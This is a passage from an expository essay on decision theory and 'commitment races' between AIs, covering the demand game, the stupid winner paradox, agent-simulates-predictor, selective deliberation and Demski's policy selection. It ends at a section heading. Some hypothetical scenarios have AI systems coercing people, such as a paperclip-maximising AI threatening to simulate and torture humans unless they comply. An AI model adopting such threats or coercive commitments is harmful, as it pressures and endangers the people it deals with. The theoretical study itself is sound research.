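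Making every commitment easy to cancel would have a drawback, because commitments also make agreements possible. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) warn in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that some of the capabilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce. One of their examples is a car that wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may make room only if the car commits to moving on instead of staying in that driver's lane. If the car's owner can cancel that commitment as soon as the gap opens, the other driver has less reason to let it in.

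## A strong predictor that loses to a stubborn human

In the timing model, an AI with a large speed lead wins by announcing its claim before the humans have bound themselves. It can't do that if both sides have to write down their claims in private. It can still use its extra thinking to predict what the humans will write, but a human who knows this can exploit that prediction.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a demand game credited to Vladimir Slepnev. A human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the dollar amount they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The AI can simulate the human perfectly. The human doesn't know how the AI works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor.

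Once the AI knows the human's number, it always does best to write whatever the human leaves. If the human is going to write 3, the AI can write 7 and get $7, while anything higher would get it nothing.

| Human writes | AI's best reply | Human gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | any number | 10 or 0 | 0 |

The human can work out this table without simulating anything, and then only has to pick a row. Writing 10 is risky, because the AI then gets nothing whatever it writes and so has no reason to write 0. If the human writes 9, the AI can still get a dollar by writing 1. So the human writes 9, and the AI predicts this and writes 1.

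The argument assumes that the AI predicts the human's demand, that it gives the best response to its prediction, and that the human knows both. If the human doesn't know this, prediction helps the AI, which gets 5 from a human who thinks 5 is fair and 7 from a modest one who writes 3. If the AI didn't always give the best response and sometimes refused a demand for 9, the human could no longer count on getting 9.

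The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the AI foresees the human's number with probability p and otherwise writes 5. Writing 9 is then worth 9p to the human and writing 5 is worth 5, so 9 is better if p is above about 56%. Gram_Stone's post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses a smaller version of the game, with numbers from 0 to 3, in which demanding 2 is better than demanding 1 if the predictor is right more than half the time. Several readers pointed out that this game is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player who is sure that the other will demand 2 does best to demand 1.

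### Earlier versions of the problem

Game theorists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Brams's *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983) considers games between an ordinary person and a superior being who foresees the person's choice. There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including Chicken, the person can get their best outcome at the being's expense. That outcome is guaranteed only if the being is omniscient and the person knows it.

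In two more of the 78 games, the being's foresight hurts both players. The person settles for their second-best outcome, although both players would prefer the person's best one. To reach that outcome, the person would have to trust the being to pass up a tempting option, and the person knows it won't.

Foresight therefore hurts a player in only a minority of these games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict the other always wins. In war, it is usually better to know the enemy's plan than to have the enemy know yours. But foresight does hurt when the players are dividing a sum, and a lot of bargaining consists of that.

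Brams thought the superior being could escape if the players were allowed to keep making moves and countermoves after their initial choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replied that it can't escape in normal games, where each player chooses once. Brams's solution would probably help little in a commitment race anyway, since the players can't take back their commitments.

An adviser's knowledge can cause similar trouble even when it is about the world rather than the rival. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), a defender faces one of two equally likely situations. The defender either guesses which one it is or declines to guess, while an attacker simultaneously chooses L or R. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

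| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guesses right** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Defender declines** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Defender guesses wrong** | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

A defender with no information declines to guess, so the attacker plays R and the defender gets 3. Suppose an AI can privately tell the defender the answer, and the attacker knows this. Whatever the attacker does, an informed defender does better by guessing. The attacker therefore expects a correct guess and plays L, and the defender gets only 2. If the attacker hadn't known about the AI, the defender would have got 4. The AI can't solve this just by promising to stay silent, because once it knows the answer it has a reason to pass it on.

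### Agent simulates predictor

The AI in the 9-against-1 game follows updateless decision theory, which is supposed to protect agents from this kind of pressure. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a blackmail case. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly has a computer virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if quite sure that the AI will pay. A best-responder would pay once the virus was out, so it gets blackmailed. An updateless agent compares policies, sees that a policy of refusing would stop the researcher from releasing the virus, and refuses.

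The same agent gives in to the demand for 9 because of how it learns about the demand. The blackmailer's decision depends on a detailed prediction of what this AI would do, so a different policy would lead to a different decision. The human has only a general belief about powerful predictors. When the AI simulates the human, it calculates that the human will demand 9, and nothing the AI might write appears to change that result. Under the theory, the agent sets aside what it observes when it chooses a policy, but in this version it doesn't set aside what it calculates.

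The problem first came up in "agent simulates predictor", Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem. As in the original, the closed box holds a million dollars only if the predictor expects the player to leave the open box alone. But this predictor knows only the player's decision theory and computing power, and it doesn't simulate the player. The player has enough computing power to simulate the predictor.

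The player uses that power to work out whether the closed box is full. Taking both boxes gets the player an extra $1,000 either way, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this from its general knowledge of the player, so it leaves the closed box empty. The player's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the player ends up with $1,000.

A player with too little computing power to run the simulation would still see the prediction as depending on its own decision. It would take only the closed box, the predictor would foresee that too, and the player would get a million dollars.

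Researchers have built a formal version in which both sides are programs that search for mathematical proofs. In one arrangement, the player can search for longer, but the predictor starts from stronger axioms, which let it prove that the player's reasoning is sound. The player takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. When the two sides swap these strengths, the player takes one box and gets the million. The example shows that the effect doesn't depend on a loose description of what the two sides know, although the losing player arguably isn't wrong to take both boxes, because it has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent.

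### The stupid winner paradox

A list of open problems in updateless decision theory includes the demand game under the name "the stupid winner paradox". Two superintelligences playing for $10 can presumably agree to take $5 each, but a human playing against a superintelligence can demand $9 and get it. The superintelligence does worse against a much weaker opponent than against its equal. About thirteen years later, a reply to the list still counted both this problem and "agent simulates predictor" as open.

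Calling the human "stupid" is a little unfair. One reader of Gram_Stone's post objected that the human is also a perfect predictor here, since the human correctly foresees that the AI will write 1. This seems right, and it makes the result less mysterious. The human can't run the AI's program, but can predict what it will write from one general fact about it. The AI has to do far more work to predict the human, and what it learns is less useful.

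This means that, past some threshold, an AI can do worse by being faster. Suppose it takes a quadrillion steps to simulate the human, and both players have to write their numbers within 100 seconds. An AI that takes a trillion steps per second gets through only a tenth of the simulation before it has to choose. A human who knows this can't rely on the AI to write 1, and both may well settle on 5. An AI a hundred times as fast finishes the simulation in ten seconds, and a human who knows that can safely write 9. The faster AI ends up with $4 less because its extra speed has moved its decision after the human's in logical time.

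The AI loses the $4 because the human expects it to finish the simulation. Actually finishing it helps the AI, because by then the human is going to write 9, and an AI that didn't know this might write 5 and get nothing. An AI that is just as fast but keeps its speed secret loses nothing, and may gain if the human makes a modest demand.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies a more general case, in which one player can accurately simulate the other in exchange for a deduction from its own payoff. A faster processor in effect shrinks the deduction. The option to simulate can help, but in some games it harms both players. The deduction that gives the best joint result also differs between games, so shrinking it isn't always an improvement. Often the simulating player gains exactly as much from the information as it loses to the deduction, so it ends up no better off.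 These results assume, as the 9-against-1 game does, that only one player can simulate and that the simulation is perfectly reliable.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that knowing more about the other side doesn't guarantee a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language models negotiated as buyers and sellers. The better-informed models worked out what the other side wanted, but tended to move toward it without getting much in return. When one model knew more about its partner than the partner knew about it, the better-informed model tended to get less in return for its concessions than its partner did. This is only weak support for the paradox, because these models seem to have been too accommodating, whereas the AI in the demand game makes no mistake once the human has chosen.

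### Rocks, cardboard and people

One response is that this needs no explanation. A rock on the accelerator wins at Chicken against any driver, however intelligent, and nobody thinks the driver should envy the rock. A commenter on Gram_Stone's post says the rock wins because it has nothing to lose, not because it is stupid. Another replies that the rock could equally be described as wanting to win but being unable to act on it, since it would behave the same way.

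The rock's inflexibility helps it because the other player can't change what it does. The rock argument is right that stupidity alone doesn't win the game, since a stupid player who panicked and wrote 2 would get only 2. But having nothing to lose doesn't explain the human's success. The human wants the money, could have had 5, and gets nothing if the AI writes anything above 1.

A reply to the list of open problems made a stronger form of the argument, saying that the puzzle stipulates that the weak player is a "$9 rock", so its victory isn't surprising. This mostly restates the problem. The human chose 9 after reasoning about how the AI would respond, and would have chosen something else against an AI that responded differently. The AI may as well take its dollar when it faces a real rock, since giving in doesn't produce more rocks, but people like this human demand 9 because they expect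 the AI to give in.

One commenter asks why the AI doesn't make itself simple too, by rewriting itself to put down 9 every time. That would work only if the human found out before writing a number. Otherwise both would write 9 and get nothing. The AI's speed may help it commit first, by rewriting itself and showing the human its new program in time. This gives the AI a way out, but it also puts the two back in an ordinary commitment race.

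People already use a version of this method. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) gives the example of a collective bargaining committee whose standing mandate prevents it from adjusting what it will accept as a deadline approaches. If the other side understands the mandate, it may concede rather than risk a breakdown. But somebody chose the mandate, and the other side can respond by adopting one too.

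Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a 2009 online discussion with Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky granted that a piece of cardboard with a move written on it goes first in logical time, though it can't adapt to anything more complicated. But if someone wrote the move because they expected a particular response, their choice depends on that response, and it is doubtful that the cardboard really goes first. Another participant noted that rivals may suspect a plot when a player looks too simple, and that if enough agents pose as simple players, the disguise stops working for all of them.

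This is a good argument against an AI that deliberately makes itself simple, because rivals have a reason to refuse it. It is much weaker against the human in the demand game. People didn't make themselves bad at simulating superintelligences to gain an advantage, so a rival can't refuse them on those grounds. But the human did choose to write 9, and the AI could refuse because of that choice.

### Choosing to compute less

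Yudkowsky argued in the same discussion that extra computing power can't hurt a rational agent, since the agent can always use less of it. The AI in the demand game could leave the simulation unfinished and choose as a slower AI would.

Dai replied that having the option to compute less isn't the same as having less computing power. The two were discussing agents that follow Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and so choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. If one such agent decides to think less about its opponent so that it can move first, its opponent may decide the same thing for the same reason. In the demand game, both would then write 9 and get nothing. The opponent might also not believe a powerful agent is holding back. An agent that plainly lacks the computing power has neither problem.

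Dai also gave an example in which the extra power hurts both sides. Two similar agents play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first. While the second is uncertain about the first's move, it can treat the two decisions as linked and has a reason to cooperate. Once it has computed the move, it no longer sees a link, so it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. The second agent could not choose to compute less, because in Dai's formulation of the theory a separate subroutine did the mathematics and the agent had no control over how far it went.

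Yudkowsky thought computing power was irrelevant, because simple games take very little computation to analyse and what matters is which player's decision depends on the other's. He argued that if both players want to move first in logical time, probably neither will. That seems a reasonable guess about two equals, and it fits the expectation that two superintelligences would split the $10 evenly. It is less convincing for a human and a superintelligence, because only the superintelligence can simulate the other player. Yudkowsky said he wasn't persuaded that his theory produced stupid winners, but he also said it was incomplete on logical order, which decides the demand game.

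Computing less could still work against a human, despite Dai's objection. The worry about correlation is weaker there, because the AI has no equally fast opponent whose choice might mirror its own. The worry about trust remains. A human who believes that the AI will finish the simulation writes 9 even if the AI stops early, and an AI that stopped early and wrote 5 would get nothing. To gain from thinking less, the AI needs a design that lets it stop, and it has to convince the human, before they pick a number, that it will stop.

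## An AI that thinks at length but does not model its rivals

The AI in the demand game ends up with $1 because the human expects it to work out what the human will write. An AI could be designed to avoid this by putting off only its thoughts about what particular rivals will do. It could study mathematics, game theory and its own values for as long as it likes, then look at its rivals safely once it had settled how to bargain. This strategy, called selective deliberation, provides the most direct argument that a fast AI can think before it commits.

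This approach relies on the difference between thinking steps and logical time. If an AI becomes logically later than a rival only by thinking about that rival's decision, it can take any number of other steps without becoming later, and a faster AI can take more of them.

### Early versions of the proposal

In the comments on Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, the reader who imagined AIs haggling over a used car also assumed that a sensible AI would first build itself an enormous mind, then think very carefully about bargaining before it simulated anyone. The reader thought such a mind would probably find the right commitments. Kokotajlo agreed that this was plausibly a good rule, but said that the AIs people build won't automatically follow it. He added that thinking about acausal bargaining is in a sense already taking part in it, since others may be predicting those thoughts and acting on their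 predictions.

A more precise version had already come up in September 2019, in a discussion of whether people could compete with hostile AIs for resources first and settle their hardest questions later. One participant worried that some of those questions have to be settled early, as measured by computation rather than by the clock, so the competition itself would use up time people can't spare. Another replied that most computation doesn't count, because an AI becomes later in logical time only by learning about bargaining. An AI that designs a better cooling system for its hardware, for example, learns almost nothing about how distant civilisations bargain.

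The reply also noted that an AI competing on Earth might be an exception, because it would have to bargain with other AIs there and might learn from this what to expect from more distant ones. To prevent that, its designers could have it refuse to deal with distant civilisations and commit it to eventually handing those decisions over to a naive AI that knows nothing the first one has learned. The naive AI would be as early in logical time as its programmers were when they wrote it, even if a century had passed since. But someone would have to decide when to switch it on and what to tell it about the world, and those choices could pass on some of what the first AI knew. The participant who suggested this also thought it far from obvious that the extra learning would do harm.

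Kokotajlo later proposed something similar, to keep an AI from either committing too soon or learning too much about agents that have already committed. He suggested that an AI first make a cautious commitment to keep reasoning without yet thinking much about what exploitative agents might do. It would study commitment races and cooperation until it found and adopted a bargaining strategy with good properties. Kokotajlo thought things might mostly work out if AIs did this before they learned too much about one another.

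This is still an early commitment, but it seems fairly low-risk. It binds the AI to an order of topics instead of a demand, so the AI would probably lose much less by adopting it too hastily than by hastily claiming 8 out of 10.

### The claim that there is no time pressure

The boldest version is *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). It begins with a story set in 2050, in which people with a friendly superintelligence simulate other ways history could have gone. One simulation contains an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The AI has worked out that someone may be simulating it, and it threatens to simulate them one day and torture them unless they make paperclips. Shutting down the simulation doesn't help, because similar AIs may exist elsewhere. The people should have committed to refusing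 all such threats before they ran the simulation, because the paperclip maker would then have had nothing to gain by threatening them.

The 2025 post denies that the pressure to commit early described in *The Commitment Races problem* exists, and recognises only two deadlines. An AI has to commit before it reads its rivals' commitments by simulating them, and before its own reasoning has become so long that no rival could simulate it, even with a computer the size of a galaxy. The AI controls the first deadline because it chooses when to simulate its rivals, and the second seems very distant.

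However, the second deadline is distant only if rivals are willing to do that much computing. The reader who proposed the enormous mind also imagined rivals that simulate an AI for 100 cycles and never find out that it saw its mistake on the 101st. The AI would need a good policy within 100 cycles to deal with such rivals, and a faster processor would only get it to the hundredth cycle sooner. The rivals would also be at a disadvantage, because they would learn what the AI was inclined to do at the start but not what it will do in the end.

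If both AIs commit without looking, their demands may conflict. The post has a rule to limit the damage. Suppose each AI demands 51% of a pie, leaving 49% for the other, and they start with half each. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, then another half point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each punishment increases the other's shortfall, which triggers more punishment, but the amounts shrink and both AIs end up with 47%.

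The extra punishment discourages greedy guesses. Without it, an AI could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% if its rival happened to ask for only 30%, and would still get 49% if its rival asked for 51%. With the punishment, if both follow the rule, an AI that demands 70% against a rival demanding 51% gets only 28%.

The rule works better the closer the two demands come to adding up to 100%. If both AIs demand d percent, where d is above 50, each ends up with 200 − 3d percent. Demands of 55% leave each with 35%, demands of 60% leave 20%, and demands of two-thirds or more leave nothing. The rule would therefore not have helped the hasty AIs in the timing model, which each claimed 8 out of 10. The post predicts that superintelligences will make closely matching demands, but the two sides in this debate disagree mainly about that prediction.

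The author lost confidence within days. In a note of 13 April, they put the chance that the solution works at 75%, citing the risk that an AI would accidentally imagine a rival accurately enough for the rival to influence it before it had committed. In a note of 16 April, they reported a possibly fatal flaw.

The flaw involves rivals as inflexible as the rock on the accelerator in Chicken. The post had dismissed these "rocks" because it held that no powerful agent could become one and have others know it before they made their own commitments. But an AI choosing its policy could add an exception for any rival that became a rock before that rival could have known about the exception, and give in to it. Giving in to such a rival is better than fighting it, and the exception doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become a rock, because it covers only rivals that couldn't have known about it. Careful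 AIs therefore have a reason to add the exception, and if they do, an agent that commits without knowing about it gets what it demands.

The exception is a problem for selective deliberation because it rewards ignorance of bargaining in general as well as ignorance of particular rivals. An AI that studies game theory for long enough will think of the exception and then no longer qualify for it. An agent that rushed in order to exploit the exception wouldn't qualify either. The flaw therefore seems serious but perhaps not fatal. It gives careful AIs a reason to yield to agents that rushed for some other reason, but it probably encourages rushing only in agents that vaguely believe it helps.

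A commenter had argued that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. The author came to think this might better explain how races could end fairly. For this to work, the refusal must influence minds too simple to simulate the AI. The author at first thought this was impossible, then thought it might happen if the AI's reasoning is built from simpler parts that those minds can imagine. The author still hoped the pie rule would keep small conflicts from becoming disasters, but no longer argued that resisting a rival's influence is as easy as not simulating it.

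### Refusing to look

Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay had used the game of Chicken to defend not looking at a rival's commitments. If driver B wears a blindfold, driver A gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel, because B won't see it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. In general, a party can make a commitment aimed at it useless by refusing to look.

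The reader also suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps to tell a blindfolded driver whether the other car has swerved. Two drivers with scanners would be back in ordinary Chicken, with no reason to remove their steering wheels. Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a scanner might lose to one with only a blindfold, because only the driver with the scanner can react to the other. If both drivers expected their opponent to use a scanner, they might both leave theirs at home and crash. The reader answered that leaving the scanner at home gains nothing unless the other driver knows about it, so the drivers are still competing over who can see what.

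The reader thought the argument was even stronger for distant agents, since either one can end the contact by not simulating the other. Kokotajlo objected that this only stops the AI from seeing its rival. The rival can still see the AI, and can see that it will act on its prior. Refusing to look is therefore much like committing to act on one's prior in the hope that others will notice and adapt.

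With the payoffs for Chicken given earlier, the outcome then depends heavily on the prior. A blindfolded driver who thinks the other will go straight with a probability below one in ten does best to go straight. A watching driver who understands this will swerve, so the blindfold works as well as throwing out the wheel. But if both drivers are blindfolded with this prior, they crash. A blindfolded driver who puts the probability above one in ten swerves, and a watching rival can take advantage by going straight.

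Kokotajlo seems right that the blindfold is a kind of commitment, but it can be a mild one. In the timing model, suppose an AI will claim 5 after 1,000 steps without looking at its rival's claim. A rival that knows this can't gain by rushing to claim 8, so it does best to claim 5 too. The blindfold then achieves what the sealed claims did, without needing a referee. A rival that doesn't know about the blindfold may claim 8 anyway, and then both get nothing.

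### Whether an AI can keep its rivals out of mind

Selective deliberation also requires the AI to learn about bargaining without learning about its rivals. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto warns that even thinking about basic game-theoretic incentives can reveal something about a rival's strategy. He describes guessing what a rival might do as a very coarse simulation of that rival.

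For example, suppose an AI proves that whoever commits first in Chicken beats a best-responder. It can infer that other capable agents have probably proved the same thing, and that some have acted on it. Its estimate of the chance that a rival will go straight then rises, even though it hasn't thought about any particular rival. If the estimate passes one in ten, the AI will swerve. Studying its own values carries a similar risk, because an AI that works out what it would demand also learns what a similarly built AI would probably demand.

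The 2025 post argued that an AI can easily avoid modeling a rival, because real agents are the products of long, complicated histories such as evolution, which the AI doesn't have to simulate. This is a good argument that an AI is unlikely to produce a detailed copy of a rival by accident, but it does little to rule out a coarse guess, which may be enough.

One of Soto's readers proposed a filter in which a separate program does the risky thinking in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the system) and passes on only true and useful conclusions. If the program returned nothing, the AI would be instructed to move on without asking why. Otherwise, it might infer something from the silence, such as that the news about a rival was bad.

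Soto doubts that such a filter can work for every possible set of starting beliefs. If the filter lets through news of a rival's commitment whenever the AI would do best to give in, a rival that can predict this will make the commitment. A filter that blocks all news of commitments removes that incentive, but it also blocks warnings that could have prevented a crash. The AI therefore has to choose what to let through before it knows what the news is, and it may choose badly.

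Soto is more hopeful about particular cases. An AI might notice that whole areas of thought are usually safe without inspecting each fact in them, and Soto thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe. People could also make sure a young AI learns ideas that already look safe, such as safe Pareto improvements. Soto's main worry is that an AI might realize it could be in a race while its beliefs about other important subjects are still wild, which makes the choice of prior a separate problem.

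Hardware design and most of mathematics probably carry little information about rivals. Game theory probably carries much more, and it is also the subject an AI most needs to choose a good commitment. Selective deliberation is therefore safest on the subjects that least improve the AI's bargaining.

An AI that does not model its rivals can also miss good deals. Some kinds of cooperation require each agent to model the others, for example when each will do its part of a joint plan only if it is confident that the rest will do theirs. Soto points out that agents in a commitment race may avoid this kind of thinking. An AI that only postpones modeling its rivals can still cooperate later, if the policy it chose in the meantime allows such a plan.

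### How speed changes the risk

The effect of speed depends on whether the AI stops after a fixed number of steps or at a fixed time. Suppose the AI needs n steps to settle its policy, and each step has a small chance h of accidentally revealing what a rival will do. The AI then settles its policy without such an accident with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. If n is 1,000, as for a careful AI in the timing model, this probability is about 90% when h is one in 10,000 and 37% when h is one in 1,000. With a fixed number of steps, a faster AI finishes sooner but has the same chance of an accident, because the formula doesn't depend on speed.

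Speed helps if an outside deadline would otherwise cut the AI's study short. Once the AI has finished studying and settled its policy, an accident does little harm.

But a faster AI also reaches its first accident sooner by the clock. Suppose h is one in a trillion and the AI takes a million steps per second. It then takes about twelve days, on average, to stumble on something unsafe. An AI a thousand times faster takes about 17 minutes. If designers let each AI study for a week before committing, the slower one would have a 45% chance of an accident, and the faster one would be practically certain to have one. Designers could avoid this by limiting study in steps instead of days, but then the faster AI would get no more thought than the slower one.

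Real thinking steps vary in risk, so the choice of subject matters more than these figures suggest. If most of the risk comes from game theory, a fast AI can safely do an enormous amount of other work, but it can't use its speed freely to think about how to bargain. To think about bargaining for longer at the same overall risk, it has to lower h by getting better at recognising which thoughts would lead it to model its rivals. Halving h allows about twice as many steps at any processor speed.

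## An updateless agent choosing when to stop learning

An AI that avoids thinking about its rivals does so because learning about them might weaken its position. An updateless agent can learn anything, but tries to avoid the same harm by responding to what it learns in the way that looked best from its prior. If this works, an AI doesn't need to commit early, and a fast AI can use its extra thinking steps however it likes.

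### Counterfactual mugging

The usual illustration is counterfactual mugging. Soto's version uses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules before the toss.

Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that updates in the ordinary way would therefore like to bind itself to pay before the toss. If it can't, it refuses on heads, and so it gets nothing on tails. An updateless agent pays on heads without having bound itself, because paying was part of the best policy before the toss.

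Paying is the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect, as long as it judges the agent correctly with probability above 55%.

*Updateless Decision Theory* describes an updateless agent as behaving as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make. The earliest of the theory's several versions, UDT 1.0, picks the best action for each observation separately, while UDT 1.1 picks a whole policy and then follows it. In Wei Dai's example of the difference, someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other, and they get $10 each if their choices differ. An agent that chooses a whole policy can choose "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2", so both copies get the money.

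The same problem arises with facts an agent can learn just by thinking. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, having picked that digit without knowing what it is. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even, and pays $1,000 if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is again worth $450. An agent that calculates the digit first and then does what looks best will refuse to pay if the digit is even, so it gets nothing if the digit is odd.

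Here the agent loses the $450 by doing arithmetic and acting on the answer, without anyone showing it anything. A faster AI can calculate more digits before anyone makes it an offer, so it has more opportunities to make this mistake. But it also has good reasons to calculate, since mathematics has many other uses. Soto points out that if the digit's only other use were to answer a question on a quiz show, the agent could plan to calculate it on the show and then forget it. Usually, though, an agent can't foresee all the uses of a fact.

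Few agents will face this exact mugging, but Soto argues that bargaining often has the same structure. In Chicken, a policy of going straight even when the other driver does too causes a crash in one possible future and leads the other driver to swerve in another. Whether the policy is worth having depends on how likely each future looked beforehand.

### Working out the commitment later

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay saw updatelessness as a way out of the race, comparing it to the power to travel back in logical time. An agent facing blackmail can ask what it would have committed to if it had thought of the situation earlier, with its present intelligence, and then do that. It doesn't have to commit while it is young and ignorant.

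The reader pictured an agent's possible life as a tree, with a branch for everything it might observe or decide. Planning for every branch in advance would take far too much work. An updateless agent can wait to see which branch it is on, then work out what it would do there under the best plan for the whole tree. This would suit a fast AI well, because it could do the work when needed. The reader admitted that even this is too much work in practice, and that a clever agent of this kind might be hard for others to predict. That could be a disadvantage, since a policy of refusing blackmail deters only blackmailers who can foresee the refusal.

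Kokotajlo replied that everything depends on how one specifies the hypothetical. The agent's present intelligence includes what it has learned, and some of that is knowledge it is supposed to set aside. He had heard of several ways to decide which knowledge the agent keeps, and as far as he could recall, they all failed. An agent that keeps too much of its present knowledge gives in to threats, while one that keeps too little makes commitments that look stupid in retrospect.

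Some invented numbers show both failures. A blackmailer demands 3 and will otherwise destroy something worth 10. Every blackmailer threatens an AI that they expect to pay, so a policy of paying costs 3. If the AI's policy is to refuse, only blackmailers who don't care about its policy still threaten it. If they make up a tenth of blackmailers, refusing costs 1 on average, so the AI should refuse. But suppose the AI imagines an earlier self that already knows this threat has arrived. For that self, refusing costs 10 and paying costs 3, so it would have "committed" to paying, and blackmailers who foresee this will threaten the AI.

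Now suppose the AI has learned that half of all blackmailers are stubborn. Refusing costs 5 on average, so paying is the better policy. If the hypothetical also removes this knowledge, the AI goes back to its early guess of a tenth, refuses, and loses more than it had to.

The AI in this example should keep the general fact about blackmailers and drop the fact that one has threatened it. The two can be hard to separate, because an AI may have learned how common stubborn blackmailers are partly by receiving threats from them. Faster thinking lets the AI work out the consequences of a given hypothetical in more detail, but it doesn't determine which facts the hypothetical should include.

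### Policy selection

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) replaces the imagined earlier self with a real one. The agent thinks for a short time, chooses a policy, and then thinks for much longer about how to carry it out.

The method needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that the agent hasn't worked out yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presents an algorithm that does this for every statement in a formal language and improves the probabilities as it runs. These include statements about unproved conjectures, the results of long computations, and the algorithm's own probabilities. Such an algorithm, called a logical inductor, works somewhat like a betting market. The price of a bet on a statement serves as its probability, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trading program with limited computing power can keep exploiting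 them.

The agent chooses its policy after n steps and acts after N steps, where N is much larger than n.

1. It runs the inductor for n steps.
2. It uses these early beliefs to estimate how well each available policy would do, and picks the best. A policy is a program that takes in the agent's later beliefs and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor on to N steps.
4. It gives the resulting beliefs to the policy it picked, and takes whatever action the policy returns.

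The agent picks the policy π that maximizes Eₙ[U | the agent's policy is π], where U measures how well things turn out and Eₙ is the expectation under the agent's beliefs after n steps. It then takes the action π(P_N), where P_N stands for its beliefs after N steps. Occasionally it picks a policy at random instead, to learn what other policies lead to.

In the mugging with a digit of pi, suppose the digit is too hard to calculate in n steps. The agent's early beliefs give the digit a 50% chance of being even, so the agent picks a policy that includes paying. By step N it may know that the digit is even, but it pays anyway. The policy can still use the agent's other later beliefs in the ordinary way.

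The method also handles "agent simulates predictor", the puzzle in which a player with more computing power than the predictor takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. If n is small enough, the weaker predictor can work out which policy the player will choose. The player, which hasn't yet simulated the predictor, sees that a policy of taking only the closed box will get it the million dollars. Its extra computing power no longer hurts it, because it uses that power only after choosing the policy.

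### What small and large n cost

If n is too small, the agent chooses its policy from poor beliefs. Demski later noted in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that logical induction guarantees essentially nothing about the quality of early beliefs. A reader of the 2017 post warned that an AI that chooses too early might hand control to entities that people don't think exist, because it still assigns their existence non-negligible probability.

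If n is too large, the agent learns things it would have been better off ignoring. It may work out the digit of pi before it picks a policy and then refuse to pay, or work out what a rival will demand and then choose a policy of giving in. A smaller n protects the agent in more of these cases, but Demski accepts that it also requires the agent to take crazier possibilities seriously.

The trade-off is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose an AI has an n/(n + 100) chance of choosing a sensible policy after n steps, and each step has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing something about a rival that leads the AI to give in. The AI succeeds if it chooses a sensible policy before this happens.

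| n | Policy is sensible | Nothing harmful revealed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 99% | 9% |
| 100 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 270 | 73% | 76% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 37% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 99% | under 0.01% | almost 0% |

The best choice is to stop after about 270 steps, whatever the AI's speed. An AI that takes ten steps a second gets there in 27 seconds, and one that is a million times faster gets there in 27 microseconds. Extra speed helps only if a deadline would otherwise stop the AI sooner. With ten seconds to decide, the slow AI gets only 100 steps and succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 56% at 270 steps.

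The AI also has to know that 270 is the right number. If the chance of a harmful discovery were one in 100,000 per step, the best n would be about 3,100, and the AI would succeed 94% of the time. If it used that n when the real chance was one in 1,000, it would succeed only 4% of the time. The AI could try to find out the real chance, but that takes thinking steps too, and some of them might reveal the things it is trying not to learn yet.

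Demski suggests that n might be the logarithm of N. With logarithms to base 2, an AI that can take a million steps before acting would choose its policy after 20 of them. An AI a thousand times as fast could take a billion steps in the same time, and would choose after 30. Almost all of its extra speed would go into carrying out the policy. But the logarithm is only an example of a function that grows slowly, and there is no particular reason that 20 or 30 steps would be the right number for a given bargain.

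Demski calls the method a dirty trick, partly because it gives no guidance on choosing n. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* ends by asking whether there is a principled way to find the right n. Demski thought it would be surprising if there were, but also surprising if nothing formal could be said about the question. An agent could use a still earlier stage of the inductor to choose n, and *Predictable Exploration* considers a chain of such stages, each deciding how the next will decide. Someone would still have to choose the earliest stage that should have any influence.

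For some problems, no choice of n seems to work. In one, an agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up if the agent is crossing as a random experiment. Demski sketches a proof, which he had not checked in detail, that the agent will eventually convince itself never to cross except as an experiment. As long as n keeps growing with N, however slowly, the agent eventually finds the argument.

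### Letting the agent decide when to stop

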